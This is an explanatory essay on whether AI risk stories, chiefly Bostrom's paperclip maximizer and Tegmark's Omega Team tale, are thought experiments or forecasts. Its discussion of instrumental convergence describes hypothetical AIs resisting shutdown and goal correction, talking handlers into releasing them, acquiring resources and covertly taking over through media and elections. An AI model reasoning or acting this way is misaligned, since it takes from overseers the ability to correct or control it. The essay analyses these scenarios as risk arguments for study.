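# AI risk stories read as predictions: the paperclip maximizer, the Omega Team and others

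## What separates a thought experiment from a forecast

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often put their arguments into invented stories. Two of the best known are by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some readers treat these stories as teaching examples, while others check them against events, as they would a forecast, and conclude that the author was right or wrong about the future.

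The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003) describes it in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the longer one, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it begins to turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

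Tegmark's story opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Nautilus published it as an excerpt titled *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, builds an AI nicknamed Prometheus that excels at programming other AI systems and so at improving itself. The team hides its plan from the other employees, who consider its members dreamers. The team uses Prometheus to earn money, build a media empire and steer elections, until an alliance of its companies in effect governs the world.

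*Superintelligence*, one of three terms that recur in discussions of both stories, means an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including what Bostrom lists as scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community does not qualify either, because although it can do much that no single scientist can, it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect.

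A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom called this a "top goal" in 2003. A paperclip maximizer would acquire steel and electricity only because they help it make paperclips.

A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or weeks. Bostrom thought this rise might take "days rather than years". The takeoff in Tegmark's story is similarly fast. At nine on a Friday morning, Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems, and by two that afternoon its fifth version has left them awestruck. The reasoning behind this speed goes back to the British mathematician Irving Good, whom Tegmark quotes. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

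### Thought experiments and intuition pumps

A *thought experiment* is an imagined case used to test or illustrate a claim, whether or not the case will ever occur. Few people object to using thought experiments as illustrations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996). People disagree about whether imagining a case can also show how the world is.

One such dispute produced a term that fits the AI stories well. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a set of instructions. By following them, he passes out Chinese symbols that correctly answer questions, yet he understands none of it. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that if the man does not understand Chinese by running the program, "neither does any other digital computer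 solely on that basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*).

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied the same year that Searle had built an *intuition pump*, a thought experiment made to draw out a particular intuitive judgment. In the key passage, reprinted in the essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Dennett describes such a device as "a persuader or pedagogical tool" for getting people to see a truth its maker believes he has already found, and not usually a way to discover one. He said that he loved using intuition pumps himself, but that people can abuse them, and that Searle had done so by presenting the case misleadingly.

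Dennett made clearer what he meant by abuse in June 1982, when he and Searle argued in The New York Review of Books. He objected to the phrase "bits of paper", which Searle had used to ridicule the idea that a man and the paper together might understand Chinese even though the man alone does not. A program able to carry on any conversation would be many orders of magnitude larger than any yet written, so Dennett proposed picturing the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He thought it much less obvious that a system of that size could have no powers that the man lacks. Searle answered that size was irrelevant, since neither the man nor the library has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. Even if the man memorized the whole rule book and worked outdoors, he wrote, there would still be no understanding of Chinese anywhere. The two never agreed on whether the phrase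 "bits of paper" had created the intuition that the system doesn't understand Chinese or had merely accompanied a sound argument.

Dennett's collaborator Douglas Hofstadter suggested testing any thought experiment by trying to "turn all the knobs" and seeing whether it still produces the same intuition. For the Chinese room, he and Dennett listed five knobs, including the system's size, material and speed. If a small change in an apparently irrelevant detail reverses the reader's judgment, then that detail was producing the judgment.

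Dennett thought better of intuition pumps than his first use of the term suggested. In *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"*, he told the editor John Brockman (1996) that the great images of philosophy, such as Plato's cave, are full of holes as arguments and that their value lies in structuring how people think about a problem. "They're not arguments, they're stories", he said. By 2013 he was sorting intuition pumps into excellent ones, dubious ones and a few deceptive ones. *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025) explains that he was cautious because he thought intuitions mostly reflect everyday ways of speaking, which often contain little science. An intuition should therefore be weighed against other evidence and not treated as conclusive.

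The knob test gives different results for the two AI stories. Replacing paperclips with staples changes nothing important, because the choice of object was arbitrary. But if Prometheus needed ten years to improve as much as it does in the first weekend of Tegmark's story, rival companies would have time to catch up, governments would have time to notice, and a secret takeover would look much harder. A reader who found the story convincing can then see that this was partly because of its assumption about speed.

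### Scenarios, conditional claims and forecasts

A *scenario* is a connected story of how events could unfold, with or without a probability attached. The category overlaps with thought experiments, which also mostly take narrative form, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on them. The Omega Team story is plainly a scenario, since its plot runs over several years. The paperclip maximizer is only a sentence or two long, which is barely enough to make it a scenario.

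A *conditional claim* is a claim about what would follow if some condition were met, whether or not it ever is. Someone who warns that a glass will break if it falls has not predicted that it will fall, so a glass still on the table is no evidence against the warning. Someone could test the warning by dropping the glass or by studying similar glasses that have fallen.

Unlike a thought experiment, a *forecast* is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, by a time when people can check.

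Many details of a thought experiment, such as the paperclips in the paperclip maximizer, can be replaced without changing its point. A forecaster is claiming that the details will come true, so each one adds a way to be wrong. Someone who forecast a world full of paperclip factories would be wrong if the factories made staples instead.

A scenario can give many times without giving a date. Tegmark gives the hour and the weekday of the launch. He has the media company taking in over $100 million a day three months after it opens, and the team making the world's best computer hardware within two years. But he never names the year in which Prometheus starts. Every time in the story is counted from that Friday morning, so as a claim about the real world, the timetable would mean only that events might move at this pace if somebody launched such a machine, and the passing of a particular year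 could not by itself refute that.

### What scoring requires

*Scoring* a text means comparing its claims with what happened, and giving credit or blame. Weather forecasters have done this systematically for longer than most, and they can check a forecast even if it contains no number. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* has collected methods for checking yes-or-no forecasts, such as "fog tomorrow", and worded outlooks as well as probabilities.

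Probabilities need a rule. The usual one comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form, for a single event, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to something that then happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had it not happened, the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident miss scores 1. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles these figures: 0.18 for the correct 70% forecast, and 2 for the worst possible one.) A story with no probability supplies no p. It therefore has no Brier score, good or bad.

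Brier squared the error to discourage forecasters from announcing whatever would score well instead of what they believed. He wrote that anyone who tries to beat the rule by overstating confidence is "fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster's honest estimate is q, announcing p gives an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly when p equals q. With an honest estimate of 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while announcing certainty gives a worse score of 0.30.

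A forecaster's score means little without a baseline. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original doubled scale, where lower is better, and that is impressive only because giving a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Similarly, a writer of AI stories deserves little credit for foreseeing what nearly everyone expected.

The other limit is that a single outcome hardly tests a probability, since a 70% chance is compatible with the event happening or not happening. It takes many cases to show that probabilities were badly judged. When Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, he found that rain had fallen only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, a clear sign of overconfidence that no single day could have revealed. Forecasts of AI takeover can't be checked this way because there is no comparable set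 of past cases.

### Four questions and three readings

Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on any passage about the future:

1. Does the author say that the event will happen, or only that it could, or that it would under some condition?
2. Does the author give a date?
3. Does the author give a probability?
4. What would show the author to be wrong?

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain in Washington tomorrow has a clear answer to each question. The answer to the last is a long series of 70% forecasts with rain on far fewer than 70% of the days, since a single dry day is consistent with a 70% chance of rain.

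Most writing about AI is hard to classify as either a thought experiment or a forecast. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that there seemed to be "no good ground for assigning a negligible probability" to the arrival of superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then living. Like a forecast, this gives a deadline and a probability, but the deadline is loose, perhaps a century away, and the probability is only said to be more than negligible. He did not say that superintelligence would arrive. His claim was about what the evidence justified in 2003, so to refute it a critic would have to show that there were good grounds then for dismissing the possibility. A century without superintelligence would not be enough on its own to prove him wrong.

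Readers have interpreted the paperclip maximizer and the Omega Team story in three ways. Some read a story as an *illustration* and ask whether its lesson holds, such as whether a very capable machine could have a trivial final goal. The absence of paperclip factories doesn't matter to them. Others read it as a *failed prediction*. They compare it with the AI that companies have built, or with what they think could ever happen, and fault the author for the mismatch. Those who read it as a *fulfilled prediction* make the same comparison and find a resemblance.

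Judging a story as a failed or fulfilled prediction requires a claim with a date and a degree of confidence. If the author left these out, the reader has to supply them. How much the reader must add depends on the wording, which is hedged in Bostrom's case and openly fictional in Tegmark's. Psychologists have studied whether vivid detail leads readers to assign a higher probability. The probability the reader chooses can decide the verdict by itself. Suppose the story's outcome has not occurred by the date the reader has in mind. If the reader assumes the author was certain, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible. If the reader assumes the author meant a 5% chance, the score is 0.0025, which is close to perfect. Had the outcome occurred, the same two readings of the text would score 0 and about 0.90.

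## What the paperclip maximizer was written to show

Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer in a six-page paper, mostly about other things, that he published in a 2003 volume on decision making in humans and AI. He wrote that he had no space for a thorough treatment and could attempt only a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". This caveat applies to the whole paper, including his remarks about how soon superintelligence might arrive, so it is no reason to take the paperclip example less seriously than the rest.

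Paperclips first appear in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. Bostrom thought people make many mistakes about superintelligence because they imagine it as humanlike. Under the heading that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives", he gave two examples. One is a machine that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel. The other is a machine "whose sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would fight any attempt to change that goal. Both examples were meant to show that people can't work out what a machine will want by asking what a person would want in its place.

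Bostrom returned to the example near the end of the paper, while discussing whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. One risk was that its makers would fail to give it the goal of benefiting people. They might deliberately build it to serve only a select group, or well-meaning programmers might make a "big mistake in designing its goal system." He used the paperclip factories as a crude example of what such a mistake could lead to, then gave a subtler one, a "false utopia" that people today might find attractive but in which things essential to human flourishing had been irreversibly lost.

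In 2003, Bostrom used the paperclip example to argue for care in choosing a superintelligence's goal, not against building one. He recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He feared that people would use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and he thought a superintelligence could help prevent this. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its dangers and then face those of superintelligence.

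### The four questions applied to the paper

The same few pages contain several kinds of claim about the future. The table applies the four questions from the previous section to the two paperclip passages and four other claims in the paper.

| Claim in the 2003 paper | Will it happen, or could it? | Date | Probability | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could have paperclips as its only goal | Could | None | None | Proof that very capable machines can't have arbitrary goals |
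| A design mistake could lead to paperclip factories everywhere | Could, if people build a superintelligence and make such a mistake | None | None | Proof that no such mistake could produce this goal, or that the machine could not act on it |
| Superintelligence may arrive within the lifetime of some people alive in 2003 | Could | Roughly a century | More than negligible | Good grounds, available in 2003, for dismissing the possibility |
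| The step from human-level AI to superintelligence may take days | May, once human-level AI exists | None, but a duration | None, only "perhaps" | A step that takes years would count against it |
| People will build superintelligence sooner or later | Will, if it is feasible | None | "Likely" | Hard to say, since people could always build it later |
| Superintelligence will speed up progress in all other fields | Will, once it exists | None | None | A superintelligence that exists without any such acceleration |

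Both paperclip claims are about what is possible, so a critic would have to answer them with an argument rather than a record of what has happened. But the paper also makes predictions. Bostrom said that progress "will be accelerated" and that people will "probably" have to take the gamble of superintelligence one day. He expected the final stage to be fast because getting from the AI of 2003 to human level looked much harder to him than getting from human level to superintelligence. People will be able to check that comparison if they build human-level AI.

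Bostrom made another checkable claim, that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. He cited as "preliminary experimental evidence" a 2002 role-playing test by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, who played the machine.

### Why a very capable machine could have a pointless goal

The passage on motives contains the argument that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Writers on AI now call this the *orthogonality thesis*. An exchange on the economics website Econlib (2016) included a shorter version: "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". A compact goal is one that can be described briefly.

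The argument depends on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's definition of "intelligence" as skill at finding ways to reach a goal. An agent with this skill needs a way to predict what each available action would lead to and a way to rank the results. If its predictions improve, it will get more of whatever it ranks highest, but the improvement doesn't by itself change the ranking.

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion site LessWrong that he edits with others, makes this precise. The agent's ranking depends on how many paperclips exist and how long each one lasts:

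U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

Here t₁ is how long the first paperclip exists, t₂ how long the second exists, and so on. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected U. Suppose it can make either 1,000 flimsy paperclips that last 10 years each or 300 sturdy ones that last 100 years each. The flimsy ones total 10,000 paperclip-years and the sturdy ones 30,000, so it makes the sturdy ones. If it then finds a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of yielding 100,000 flimsy paperclips, and nothing otherwise, it will prefer the gamble, because the expected total is 0.1 × 100,000 × 10 = 100,000 paperclip-years.

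A more intelligent agent would think of more options like the gamble and estimate their results more accurately. It could do this equally well if its goal were to make staples. The formula doesn't include human welfare, so the agent would consider people only where they affected the supply of paperclips.

Many people find this hard to accept. Martin Tornberg, a reader commenting on Oxford University Press's interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), called the example "nonsensical" because no superhuman intelligence would have such an unintelligent goal. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, another encyclopedia entry on the example, answers this kind of objection. According to the entry, a person who turned the Earth into paperclips would be acting stupidly by sacrificing life, love and variety, which people value, but a machine that never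 valued those things would be making no mistake by its own standards.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence", which Tornberg, unlike Bostrom, takes to include the choice of worthwhile aims. But it also involves a substantive philosophical question, which the definition in Econlib raises by adding that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have at least some motivation to do it. If that is true, a superintelligence that worked out what is right could not be wholly indifferent to morality.

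In 2003, Bostrom granted that a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. He suggested asking one to work out what people really intended by a request. But he still thought the designers had to choose its original motivations, because a machine could know what was right, or what people meant, without being motivated to act on it. The GreaterWrong editors are a little less certain. They think human values are unlikely to emerge spontaneously in a powerful AI, but they allow in a footnote that some form of moral realism might hold in practice.

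Yudkowsky once believed that superintelligences (SIs) would inevitably be benevolent. In an early exchange with Bostrom, he argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. Yudkowsky later wrote, in a mailing-list post titled *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs". So the paperclip example was aimed at a view that serious people held, including Yudkowsky, who was later one of the people who did most to spread the example.

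### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

A pointless goal does not necessarily make a machine harmful. Bostrom expected harm because of a further argument, now known as *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different final goals have reasons to take many of the same intermediate steps. These steps include staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the same goal.

In *Our weird robot apocalypse*, an August 2014 article in Salon, Bostrom explained that an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would make sure people didn't switch it off, "because then there would be fewer paper clips". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps running, and sees a 1% chance that people will switch it off before it has made any. That risk lowers its expected output by ten billion paperclips. Judged by its goal alone, the AI should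 remove the risk if doing so would lose it fewer paperclips than that. The same reasoning would apply if the AI were making something else, and doesn't require the AI to fear death.

The agent would acquire resources because matter and energy are useful for making almost anything. Yudkowsky adds that it would also do whatever science it needed to use them well. It would not have to hate people to be a danger to them, because they are, in his words, "made of atoms it can use for something else".

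Bostrom first presented an AI's tendency to keep its goal as reassuring. He wrote that someone who truly cares about you also wants to go on caring about you, and would not choose to become a person who wants to hurt you. A superintelligence that started out friendly would therefore not deliberately stop being friendly. But the same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. If it considered switching to staples, it would judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and would reject it because there would be fewer. So if the designers choose the goal well, it will probably last, and if they choose badly, the machine will resist correction.

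The writer Martin Ford challenged this argument when he interviewed Nick Bostrom for his collection *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that people change their goals all the time and asked why a superintelligence couldn't. Bostrom answered that people are "a mess", with different parts of the mind pulling in different directions, and that their goals often change without any decision. In 2003 he had likewise limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. He also told Ford that, as an exception, a machine at roughly human level might accidentally alter its goal while trying to make itself a better thinker, because it did not yet understand its own workings well enough.

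The argument also depends on how powerful the machine is. In the Oxford University Press interview, Bostrom asked readers to imagine an agent "powerful enough to get its way". A weak paperclip maximizer that attacked its owners would probably lose and then make no more paperclips, so the same goal would give it a reason to cooperate with them. This makes the example harder to test, because a weak system might behave well either because its goal is good or because it cannot yet pursue a bad one openly.

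In 2003 Bostrom called an arbitrary goal "perfectly possible". By 2014 he was also making a stronger claim, telling Oxford University Press that "most final goals" an artificial agent might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. Even if this is true, it does not follow that a real AI would probably have such a goal. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are readable because writers don't choose letters at random. The probability of disaster depends on how developers give an AI its goals and how reliably their methods work, and the two arguments do not settle either question.

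### How Bostrom told the story later

In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a factory's owners give the AI that manages production the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. A reviewer at Fourmilab retold this as a "light-hearted example" in which everything goes wrong because the factory manager "didn't hire a philosopher" to think through the goal. In the 2003 paper, the programmers make an unspecified mistake, and there is no factory manager or request for paperclips.

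Bostrom also considered an obvious remedy, asking for a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million. He argued that this might not be enough, because the machine could never be absolutely certain that it had made a million good paperclips, so it might go on making more to reduce the tiny doubt that remained.

In interviews that year, Bostrom explained that the paperclips were interchangeable with other goals. The often-repeated remark that the goal "could be anything" is Salon reporter Andrew Leonard's summary of his explanation, not a quotation. The summary was accurate, though. Bostrom told Ford in 2018 that "you could substitute almost any other goal you want for paperclips". He had given Leonard examples of kinder-sounding goals that might be no safer. An AI whose goal was to make people smile might paralyze their facial muscles in the right position, and one that maximized happiness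 might fill the universe with vats of brain tissue in a state of constant pleasure.

Bostrom's stated purpose had not changed much. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Chen (2014) reported that Bostrom had created the thought experiment to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence. People picture a very clever math nerd, or a hostile organization that programs software to conquer the world. Bostrom wanted them to consider a powerful agent that was not human at all and lacked common sense.

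When interviewers asked Bostrom about dates, he didn't mention the paperclips. "Nobody knows", he told Oxford University Press. He then described a survey of AI experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by mid-century, and said he thought human-level AI could come much sooner or much later. According to Salon, he said that superintelligence might appear within a decade, might take 80 years or might never come, though he was not betting on never. These statements are much closer to forecasts than anything in the paperclip story, so they are a better starting point for scoring his views on timing.

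Bostrom once told Oxford University Press that films and novels suffer from a "good-story bias" because they need human heroes and a plot with setbacks, whether or not such a plot is probable. He described a future in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead, after which the Earth becomes a giant computer that runs some obscure calculation for a billion years. He said something like that was "far more likely" than soldiers fighting off a robot army. The comparison doesn't imply that either story is likely, since one could be far more probable than the other even if both were very improbable.

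In 2018 Ford asked Bostrom whether the paperclip story was a good way to express the problem of aligning AI with human values. Bostrom called it a "cartoon example" and a "stand-in for a wider category of possible failures". He then retold the factory version, in which the owner is delighted at first because the AI runs the factory better as it gets smarter. Later the AI finds that it could make even more paperclips by taking control away from people.

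Others have since attributed the factory to the 2003 paper. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter hosted on Bostrom's website, describes an AI "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory" and then quotes the 2003 sentence about transforming the Earth and space. That task is not in the 2003 paper. The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, an article about Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, likewise describes an AI that takes its instructions literally.

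Bostrom's recent remarks are about AI risk in general. While promoting *Deep Utopia*, he said that he still felt "very in the dark" about what would make things better or worse. Later, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so prominent. Bostrom said it was sad that his warnings still looked plausible, and called the difficulty of aligning today's AI "an unfortunate vindication". He did not mention paperclips. He thought events had supported the worry that alignment would be hard, which is much broader than the paperclip story.

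### From paperclips to squiggles

Bostrom may not have been the first to use the example. On March 11, 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list about hostile AIs that would have none of the qualities people admire except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to people only because they judge it with all their moral faculties. Bostrom's paper, published the same year, cites Yudkowsky twice, on confinement and on friendly AI, but not for the paperclips. The two men often corresponded, so the idea could also have come up in an unrecorded conversation.

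The edit history of Alignment Forum's online encyclopedia entry *Paperclip Maximizer* shows three accounts of the idea's origin. In one, Bostrom described it first. In another, it came out of conversations between him and Yudkowsky in about 2003. In the latest, Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a community of technological optimists to which both men belonged.

In the popular reading of the paperclip maximizer, people ask an AI for paperclips and it gives them far too many. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Arun, for instance, introduces the example as a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence". On October 27, 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people misunderstood the example. When someone replied with the popular reading, he answered that this was the misunderstanding he meant, and that the lesson people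 drew from it was false.

His alternative depends on the fact that developers now train AI systems instead of writing goals into them. Training repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers so that it scores better on some set of tasks. Developers may choose a training target that doesn't capture what people really want, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. The trained system may also fail to adopt that target as its own goal, which is a failure of *inner alignment*.

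Suppose a company trains an AI to improve its customers' lives, and can measure this perfectly. The company has solved outer alignment. But training can only reward what the AI does in the situations that come up, and many goals could lead to the same behavior in those situations. The AI might acquire a goal that matches the customers' welfare during training but diverges from it once the AI has far more power. Similarly, natural selection favored people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy sugar and use contraception.

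On Yudkowsky's reading, the paperclips stand for the worthless goal that emerges from such a process without anyone asking for it. The editors renamed the GreaterWrong entry to make this clearer. In September 2020 it was still titled "Paperclip Maximizer", and the editors explained that they used paperclips because such a goal was "very unlikely to be implemented" and carried little emotional weight. By April 2023 the title was "Squiggle Maximizer", and the AI in the entry was filling the universe with microscopic squiggles shaped like paperclips. Nobody would ask for squiggles, so the new name makes it harder to imagine that the AI was following someone's careless request.

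The two readings call for different precautions. If the danger comes from badly worded requests, developers can reduce it by specifying goals more carefully. If it comes from training, they could specify the right goal and still end up with an AI that pursues something else. The popular reading also suggests that the first dangerous AI might appear in a paperclip factory. Hardly anyone finds that plausible, so the whole concern becomes easier to dismiss.

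The record is compatible with Yudkowsky's account that he originally meant the example to illustrate a failure of inner alignment, but does not establish it. His 2003 message is mainly about orthogonality and does not explain how the AI came to want paperclips, so it is equally compatible with other causes. His own LessWrong entry lists goal preservation, the pursuit of resources and the AI's indifference as key ideas that the example illustrates, but not inner alignment. Yudkowsky has also described the intended lesson more broadly, saying that a superintelligence's goal might be best satisfied by a world that even very broad-minded people would consider nearly worthless. That could result from a failure of either inner or outer alignment. The Alignment Forum's editors seem to have noticed the uncertainty. They first wrote that inner alignment was the originally intended lesson, and later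 changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was.

Bostrom's 2003 version fits neither reading exactly. His programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, as in a failure of outer alignment, but nobody in the paper asks for paperclips, and Bostrom does not say what the programmers were trying to achieve. The popular reading matches his later versions much better, including the factory in *Superintelligence* and his warning to Ford that people must be "really, really careful" about how they specify goals. Journalists who told the story that way were following Bostrom, one of the example's two originators.

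Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the correction for similar reasons. In January 2023, one asked why the popular version was used everywhere if it was wrong. They cited *Superintelligence*, Robert Miles' videos about a stamp-collecting AI, and the widely read introduction to AI risk on the blog Wait But Why. Another reader found it strange that someone trying to save the world, with a popular blog, would let nearly everyone misunderstand his best-known example for a decade and then correct them with an unclear tweet.

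One reader thought the popular version still taught a useful lesson about precision, that if an AI pursues a slightly wrong measure of success hard enough, the measure will diverge from what people wanted. Another blamed the habit of always using the same example, arguing that with several different stories, people could have compared them and worked out which details were incidental.

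## What Tegmark offered the Omega Team story as

Bostrom told the paperclip story in a sentence or two. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) gave the Omega Team a whole prelude, with clock times, prices and profits, so readers have far more details to compare with real events. He also explained how he wanted people to take the story, but mostly in a footnote and in chapter 4.

### From a Friday morning to a world government

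The company's chief executive has picked the Omegas for their idealism as well as their talent. They know their plan is dangerous, but they think that if they don't carry it out first, someone less idealistic will. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. For safety, they keep Prometheus off the internet, but they give it a copy of much of the web to learn from. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning, while their families think they are on a company retreat. Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself by ten. By nightfall the team has version 10.0 and starts using it to make money.

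The team first earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus writes a simple program for each kind of task, and the team runs these programs on computers rented from Amazon, under the names of thousands of invented workers. Every dollar spent on computer time brings in a little over two dollars. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the proceeds on more computer time, so its money doubles every eight hours.

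If r is the hourly return, doubling in eight hours means that

(1 + r)⁸ = 2

so r is 2^(1/8) − 1, or about 0.09. The team earns about 9% an hour, when an ordinary investor, as Tegmark remarks, might be pleased with 9% a year. A day has three eight-hour periods, so the money grows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times over each day.

Tegmark doesn't say how much the team starts with, but it wouldn't need much. If it began with $18,000 at eight on Friday evening, it would have $144,000 a day later and about $1.15 million by Sunday evening, a profit of about $1 million on the second day. At the same rate, it would have about $38 billion by the following Friday. Tegmark prevents this by having the team run short of tasks and find that it can't earn more than about $1 million a day on the site without attracting attention.

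The team then considers computer games. It expects that Prometheus could make one in a day with $1 million of computer time, and that the game might bring in $250 million in a week. The money would double roughly eight times in eight days (2⁸ = 256), growing about 3% an hour. But games need full access to the player's computer, and a security specialist persuades the others that Prometheus might use a game to escape. They choose films instead, which they think are safe.

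On Sunday night the team watches Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*. Making it has used up most of that day's $1 million. Their streaming site opens the next Friday and takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. Most episodes cost 49 cents, so $100 million a day means more than 200 million paid episodes. The tenfold rise in two months means that revenue doubles about every 18 days, which is much slower growth than on the first weekend.

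The rest of the plot takes years. Prometheus writes research reports that scientists and engineers use to build better computers, believing that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Companies that the team secretly controls sell new batteries, solar panels and drugs, and their robots gradually replace most workers in farming, manufacturing and transport. Within a year the team has opened free news channels, which it deliberately runs at a loss to win people's trust. About two years after the launch, it starts using them to change people's minds.

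Support grows for seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts and open borders, most of which weaken national governments. Prometheus chooses promising candidates and helps them win landslide victories. Tegmark explains that voters go along with this because the poorest half of the world had been earning only about 4% of global income, so the team's companies can win their loyalty with a modest share of the profits. Doubling those incomes would take only another 4% of what the world earned before. Eventually the Humanitarian Alliance, which the companies support, does most of what governments used to do. Coups and uprisings topple the few dictators who resist.

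The prelude ends without revealing what the Omegas want to do with their power. In chapter 4 Tegmark writes that this depends on their goal, "which I honestly don't know".

### What he asked readers to do with it

In the last paragraph of the prelude, Tegmark says the rest of the book is about another tale, "one that's not yet written", of humanity's real future with AI. He asks whether "something remotely like the Omega story" could occur and, if so, whether readers would want it to. He treats the first question as open, even after many pages describing how it might happen. Because he says "remotely", the answer could be yes even if nobody ever made a fortune from online tasks or cartoons.

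In a footnote near the start, Tegmark writes that he assumed the economy and technology of the time "for simplicity", although most researchers expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. Prometheus learns from Twitter and competes with Netflix because the world of 2017 was the easiest to describe, not because he expected anyone to build such a machine that year.

Tegmark also writes in the footnote that the Omegas' plan should become "even easier to pull off" if the digital economy keeps growing and people can order more services online with no questions asked. It is easy to check whether those things have happened, but much harder to check whether they have made a secret takeover easier, because other changes, such as better surveillance, could have made it harder.

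Chapter 1 deals with timing more directly. Tegmark says it is a myth that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century, and also a myth that we know it won't. In a poll of AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, the median guess for human-level AI was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. He concludes that "we simply don't know", and that people should start safety research early instead of waiting until the night before "some programmers drinking Red Bull" switch the machine on. The Omegas drink Red Bull on the morning of their launch, so he seems to be using their story as a warning against preparing too late.

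Tegmark's fullest explanation opens chapter 4, which asks whether AI could really take over the world. He calls the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films "really unrealistic and silly". He says a real takeover would need three steps: building human-level AI, using it to create superintelligence, and using or unleashing that superintelligence to take control. He argues that none of these is easy to rule out. The laws of physics seem to allow machines far more intelligent than people, a human-level AI could help design better AI, and people came to dominate other animals by outsmarting them.

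Tegmark turns to detailed scenarios because he finds these arguments "frustratingly vague". A critic can attack each step of a plot in which a superintelligence earns money from online tasks and hides behind shell companies, but has little to examine in a general argument that it could outsmart people. Tegmark promises to "poke holes in these plotlines" himself and asks readers to take them "with a grain of salt". They mainly show, he writes, that "we're pretty clueless about what will and won't happen".

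Tegmark begins with the fastest and most dramatic scenarios. He says they are valuable to explore "not because they're necessarily the most likely", but because people need to understand them well enough to take precautions in time, unless they can convince themselves that such outcomes are extremely unlikely.

This is the reasoning behind insurance, as he says in chapter 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sprinkler system would cut the chance of a $300,000 house burning down over the next 20 years from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an average loss of 0.01 × $300,000 = $3,000, so it is worth buying for less than that, even though the house would probably survive without it. Never having a fire wouldn't show that buying the sprinklers was a mistake. Similarly, Tegmark can recommend precautions against an Omega-style takeover without predicting one.

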